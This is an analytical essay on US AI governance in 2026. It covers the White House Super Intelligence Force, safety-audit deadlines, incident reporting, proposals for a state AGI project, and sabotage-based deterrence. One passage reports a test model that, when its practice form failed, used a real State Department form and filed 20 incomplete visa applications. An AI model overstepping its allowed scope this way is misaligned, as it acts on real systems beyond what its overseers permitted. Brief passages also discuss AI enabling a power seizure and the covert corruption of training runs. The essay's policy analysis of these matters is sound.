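On 4 October 2026 Trump set up the Super Intelligence Force, a task force to coordinate these efforts. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. The Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists three other officials: FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, DoD technology chief Emil Michael and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. The vice president, the defence and Treasury secretaries and David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, are also members (Ruberry, *Trump unveils AI task force*, 2026).

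The Force has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and on what the federal government should be responsible for. The deadline is 1 February 2027 if the 120 days are counted from the announcement. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, counts from the first meeting on 15 October, which would make the deadline 12 February. At that meeting, the members adopted their charter and commissioned a study of AI risks from the president's science advisers, covering cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models. They discussed no new laws or rules.

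Reuters' *US’s AI task force sets path for study and reviews* (2026) reports that Sacks will lead the risk study, while Michael will lead a committee on reporting and response, Kupor one on critical infrastructure and Ferguson one on law enforcement. Clayton and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, will oversee the September accord.

Their first case involved a test model that Anthropic had given a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and used it. The model filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026). The department processed none of them, and Anthropic reported the episode itself. The case prompted the Force's first "action", according to *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026).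 Its leaders told companies to disclose such incidents immediately and warned them against "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility". Michael is now designing the system for these reports. On 16 October three agencies, including the NSA, published advice on preparing for and responding to incidents, but companies don't have to follow it.

The most concrete result so far is a set of deadlines. On 3 December the Force's leaders and the companies agreed on dates for four goals of the accord, which remains "nonbinding", according to a Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). The companies must have internal safety teams and outside auditors by 31 December, and independent review committees and standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, according to IT之家's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制*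 (2026). *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) gives the same dates.

The auditors are due a month before the standards they are supposed to check. IT之家 adds that nobody has yet fully defined the "critical areas" that the new controls must monitor. The companies will presumably choose and pay their own auditors, much as banks paid the agencies that rated their bonds before the 2008 financial crisis. Many of those ratings turned out to be far too generous.

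In the defence act for fiscal 2026, Congress ordered the DoD to set up a separate group to consider longer-term questions, the Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee, under the deputy defence secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The committee must study how AI may develop, including artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match people at almost all mental work. It must also compare rivals' progress and propose how the DoD should adopt and control such systems. Its report to Congress is due by 31 January 2027, within two weeks of the Force's. Both groups share some officials' concerns, but the Force reports to the president and may never publish its full findings.

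### Why it matters that an intelligence official is in charge

The director of national intelligence oversees 18 agencies, including the CIA and the NSA, but can't regulate companies. Clayton has said that the FTC or the Justice Department would deal with any wrongdoing. Choosing Clayton therefore gives the Force no new legal powers, but suggests that the White House sees advanced AI largely as a security matter. The choice also has practical advantages, because Clayton can compare secret intelligence on Chinese labs with the NSA's tests of American models, and can warn a company that spies are after its weights.

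A security official is also likely to keep more secrets, even though hospitals, foreign governments and ordinary users may all need to know if a model turns out to be dangerous. Privacy is another problem, because a company's incident report may include customers' conversations, and the law restricts what intelligence agencies may collect about Americans. The new reporting system should therefore limit what companies send and who may search it.

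Michael's part in the Force is more worrying than Clayton's. Michael led the DoD's dispute with Anthropic, and the company must now report its mistakes through a system he designed. That gives it good reason to be careful about what it admits, and other companies will have noticed. Aviation has a better arrangement, under which American pilots have been able since 1976 to report safety problems confidentially to NASA instead of the regulator. NASA has no power to punish them. A similar system for AI could send reports to the Commerce Department's testing centre.

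Clayton's earlier career may explain the choice as well as his current office does. He chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices the stock market, and the accord's four layers closely resemble how listed companies check their accounts. *The national intelligence chief steering AI* (Gold, 2026) reported that the Force is concentrating on using existing law to make companies behave responsibly. This is a sensible place to start, but AI auditors do not yet have detailed rules like those financial auditors work with, and they face little legal risk so far, whereas financial auditors can be sued for approving false accounts.

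Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, saw the two June directives as the start of a more "custodial" approach. That seems about half right, because officials now want to know much more about frontier models but have given themselves hardly any new means of stopping one.

### Proposals for a larger state role

In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended that the government go much further and set up a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI. Congress would give AI, cloud and data-centre companies multiyear contracts, and the DoD would give AI the top priority rating under the Defense Production Act. Companies would still do the work, so the plan was closer to a huge subsidy than to a state laboratory. It would probably have got chips and power stations built sooner. But the commission gave little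 evidence that China was racing for AGI, and a public American programme could have prompted China to start. Congress had not set up such a programme by early December 2026.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who argued for racing China, predicted in 2024 that the government would be running some kind of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He expected the leading labs to join forces more or less voluntarily and a few hundred researchers to move into a secure facility. He thought that no start-up could protect superintelligence from Chinese spies, or should be trusted with it. Events have moved partly in the direction he predicted, as intelligence agencies now test models and help to guard them. But the labs still compete fiercely, and Anthropic has filed to sell shares to the public and is fighting the DoD in court. A merger of the labs by 2028 looks unlikely without a crisis.

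Security is the best argument for a single project. If three labs each have a 10% chance of losing their weights to a spy in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 27%. One well-guarded project with a 15% chance would be safer. However, rivals would aim all their spies at that one target, and if this raised the chance to 30%, the merger would have made theft more likely. The government could also improve each lab's security without merging the labs.

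Supporters also argue that elected leaders should control a technology this powerful. The principle is sound, but a secret project may weaken democratic control. Harry Truman was vice president for almost three months without being told what the Manhattan Project was building, and most members of Congress voted to fund it without knowing either. AI also adds a danger that the bomb did not. Anyone who wants to seize power normally needs thousands of soldiers and officials to cooperate, and some refuse. Tom Davidson and colleagues at the research group Forethought argued in 2025 that AI able to replace those people would remove this obstacle. Having several competing labs at least makes it harder for one small group to control all the best models.

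A state project might also lose many of its best people. The think tank MacroPolo studied authors at a leading AI conference in 2022 and found that 38% of the top researchers at American institutions came from China and 37% from the United States. Top-secret clearances normally require American citizenship, so a fully classified project would have to exclude many of these researchers or make a lot of exceptions. The June memorandum proposes a reserve of outside AI experts who could help agencies when needed, but they can't replace a lab's permanent staff.

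A partnership between the government and companies could avoid some of these problems. Congress tried something similar with satellites in 1962, when it created Comsat, a private company with three of its 15 directors appointed by the president. An AI version could give public directors a veto over releasing the most dangerous models, while the companies kept their staff and continued to compete. But the government might come to protect its partners. Officials who depend on a lab's models, or own its shares, have less reason to report its failures or to let a newcomer take its business.

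Comsat also led to Intelsat, an international satellite organisation that began in 1964 with 11 countries and an American share of 61%. Will MacAskill and Rose Hadshar of Forethought have suggested it as a model for an international AGI project. Allies who shared in the benefits would have less reason to build their own systems, and no single president could control the result. But decisions would be slower and more people could leak secrets. Excluding China might alarm it almost as much as an American project would, but including it would mean sharing the technology that the United States now tries to keep from it. In 1946 the United States proposed handing dangerous nuclear work to an international authority, and the Soviet Union refused, partly because the Americans would have kept their bombs until the system was working.

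### Deterrence by sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang reject a Manhattan Project for AI in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), because they expect China would attack it. They propose deterrence through "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which each country would hold back from seeking total dominance through AI because it would expect its rivals to sabotage the project. Rivals might begin by spying, then secretly corrupt a training run, and as a last resort bomb the data centre. The three also want more chipmaking in the United States, and tight controls on chips and model weights to keep dangerous AI from terrorists.

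The scheme is attractive because it needs no treaty or trust. Its name recalls nuclear deterrence, but a nuclear power retaliates after an attack that everyone can see. Under this scheme, a country has to strike first, based on a guess about what a rival's computers might soon produce. Striking too early may start a war over an ordinary AI system, but if the country waits too long, the rival may already have won.

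Sabotage may also delay a project without stopping it. Suppose each attack sets the project back two months and the rival manages one every three months. The project still makes one month of progress every three months, so work that needed another year takes three. Secrecy further weakens sabotage as a deterrent, because engineers may mistake attacks for ordinary faults.

Attacks on nuclear programmes have had mixed results. The Stuxnet computer worm wrecked about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges in 2009 and 2010, but Iran replaced them and later installed many more. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, and the historian Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer found that Saddam Hussein then turned a hesitant effort into a large secret weapons programme. AI development might be easier to disrupt because it needs huge data centres, though a country could spread the work over many smaller ones. The threat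 of sabotage probably discourages countries from openly racing for dominance, but it seems too unreliable to replace inspections, which could at least show each side whether the other had a project to sabotage.

### How well the Manhattan Project comparison holds

| | Manhattan Project | Frontier AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who held the knowledge | Mostly university scientists, whom the government recruited | Mostly the staff of a few companies |
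| Who paid | The government, about $2 billion (roughly $35 billion today) | Investors and customers, hundreds of billions of dollars a year |
| What was secret | The project's purpose, its sites and the bomb's design | Weights and training methods, but not the products |
| Who used the result | The US military | More than a billion people |

The comparison with the Manhattan Project is weakest on money. At its peak, the project took about 0.4% of US annual economic output, while the $650 billion that four technology companies planned to spend in 2026 is about 2%. The government was the only possible buyer of an atomic bomb, so scientists who wanted to build one had to work for it. AI companies can raise more from investors than Congress is likely to give them, so public funding gives the government less influence over them.

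In 1942 no company knew how to build an atomic bomb, and the Army could gather most of the people who might work it out. Today the AI companies have the experts, the model weights and years of practice, while the government has few people who have ever trained a frontier model. If the government took over a lab and the staff left, the lab's model would be out of date within months.

An advanced AI project would be much harder to keep secret than the Manhattan Project was. The Army hid whole towns from the public, but rivals can see the largest data centres from space and try the finished models for a few dollars. Even the Army failed to keep the bomb's design from Soviet spies. One of them, Klaus Fuchs, had security clearance and worked at the main laboratory, and the first Soviet bomb, tested in 1949, was nearly a copy of the one dropped on Nagasaki.

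The comparison works better for how the Army organised the project. Contractors built most of the plants. The chemical company DuPont designed and ran the reactors that made plutonium, for its costs plus a fee of one dollar, and the government owned the site. Contractors still run 16 of the Energy Department's 17 laboratories in much this way. A government that wanted more control over AI could copy this arrangement by having an AI lab's engineers work inside its own secure data centres, without buying the lab.
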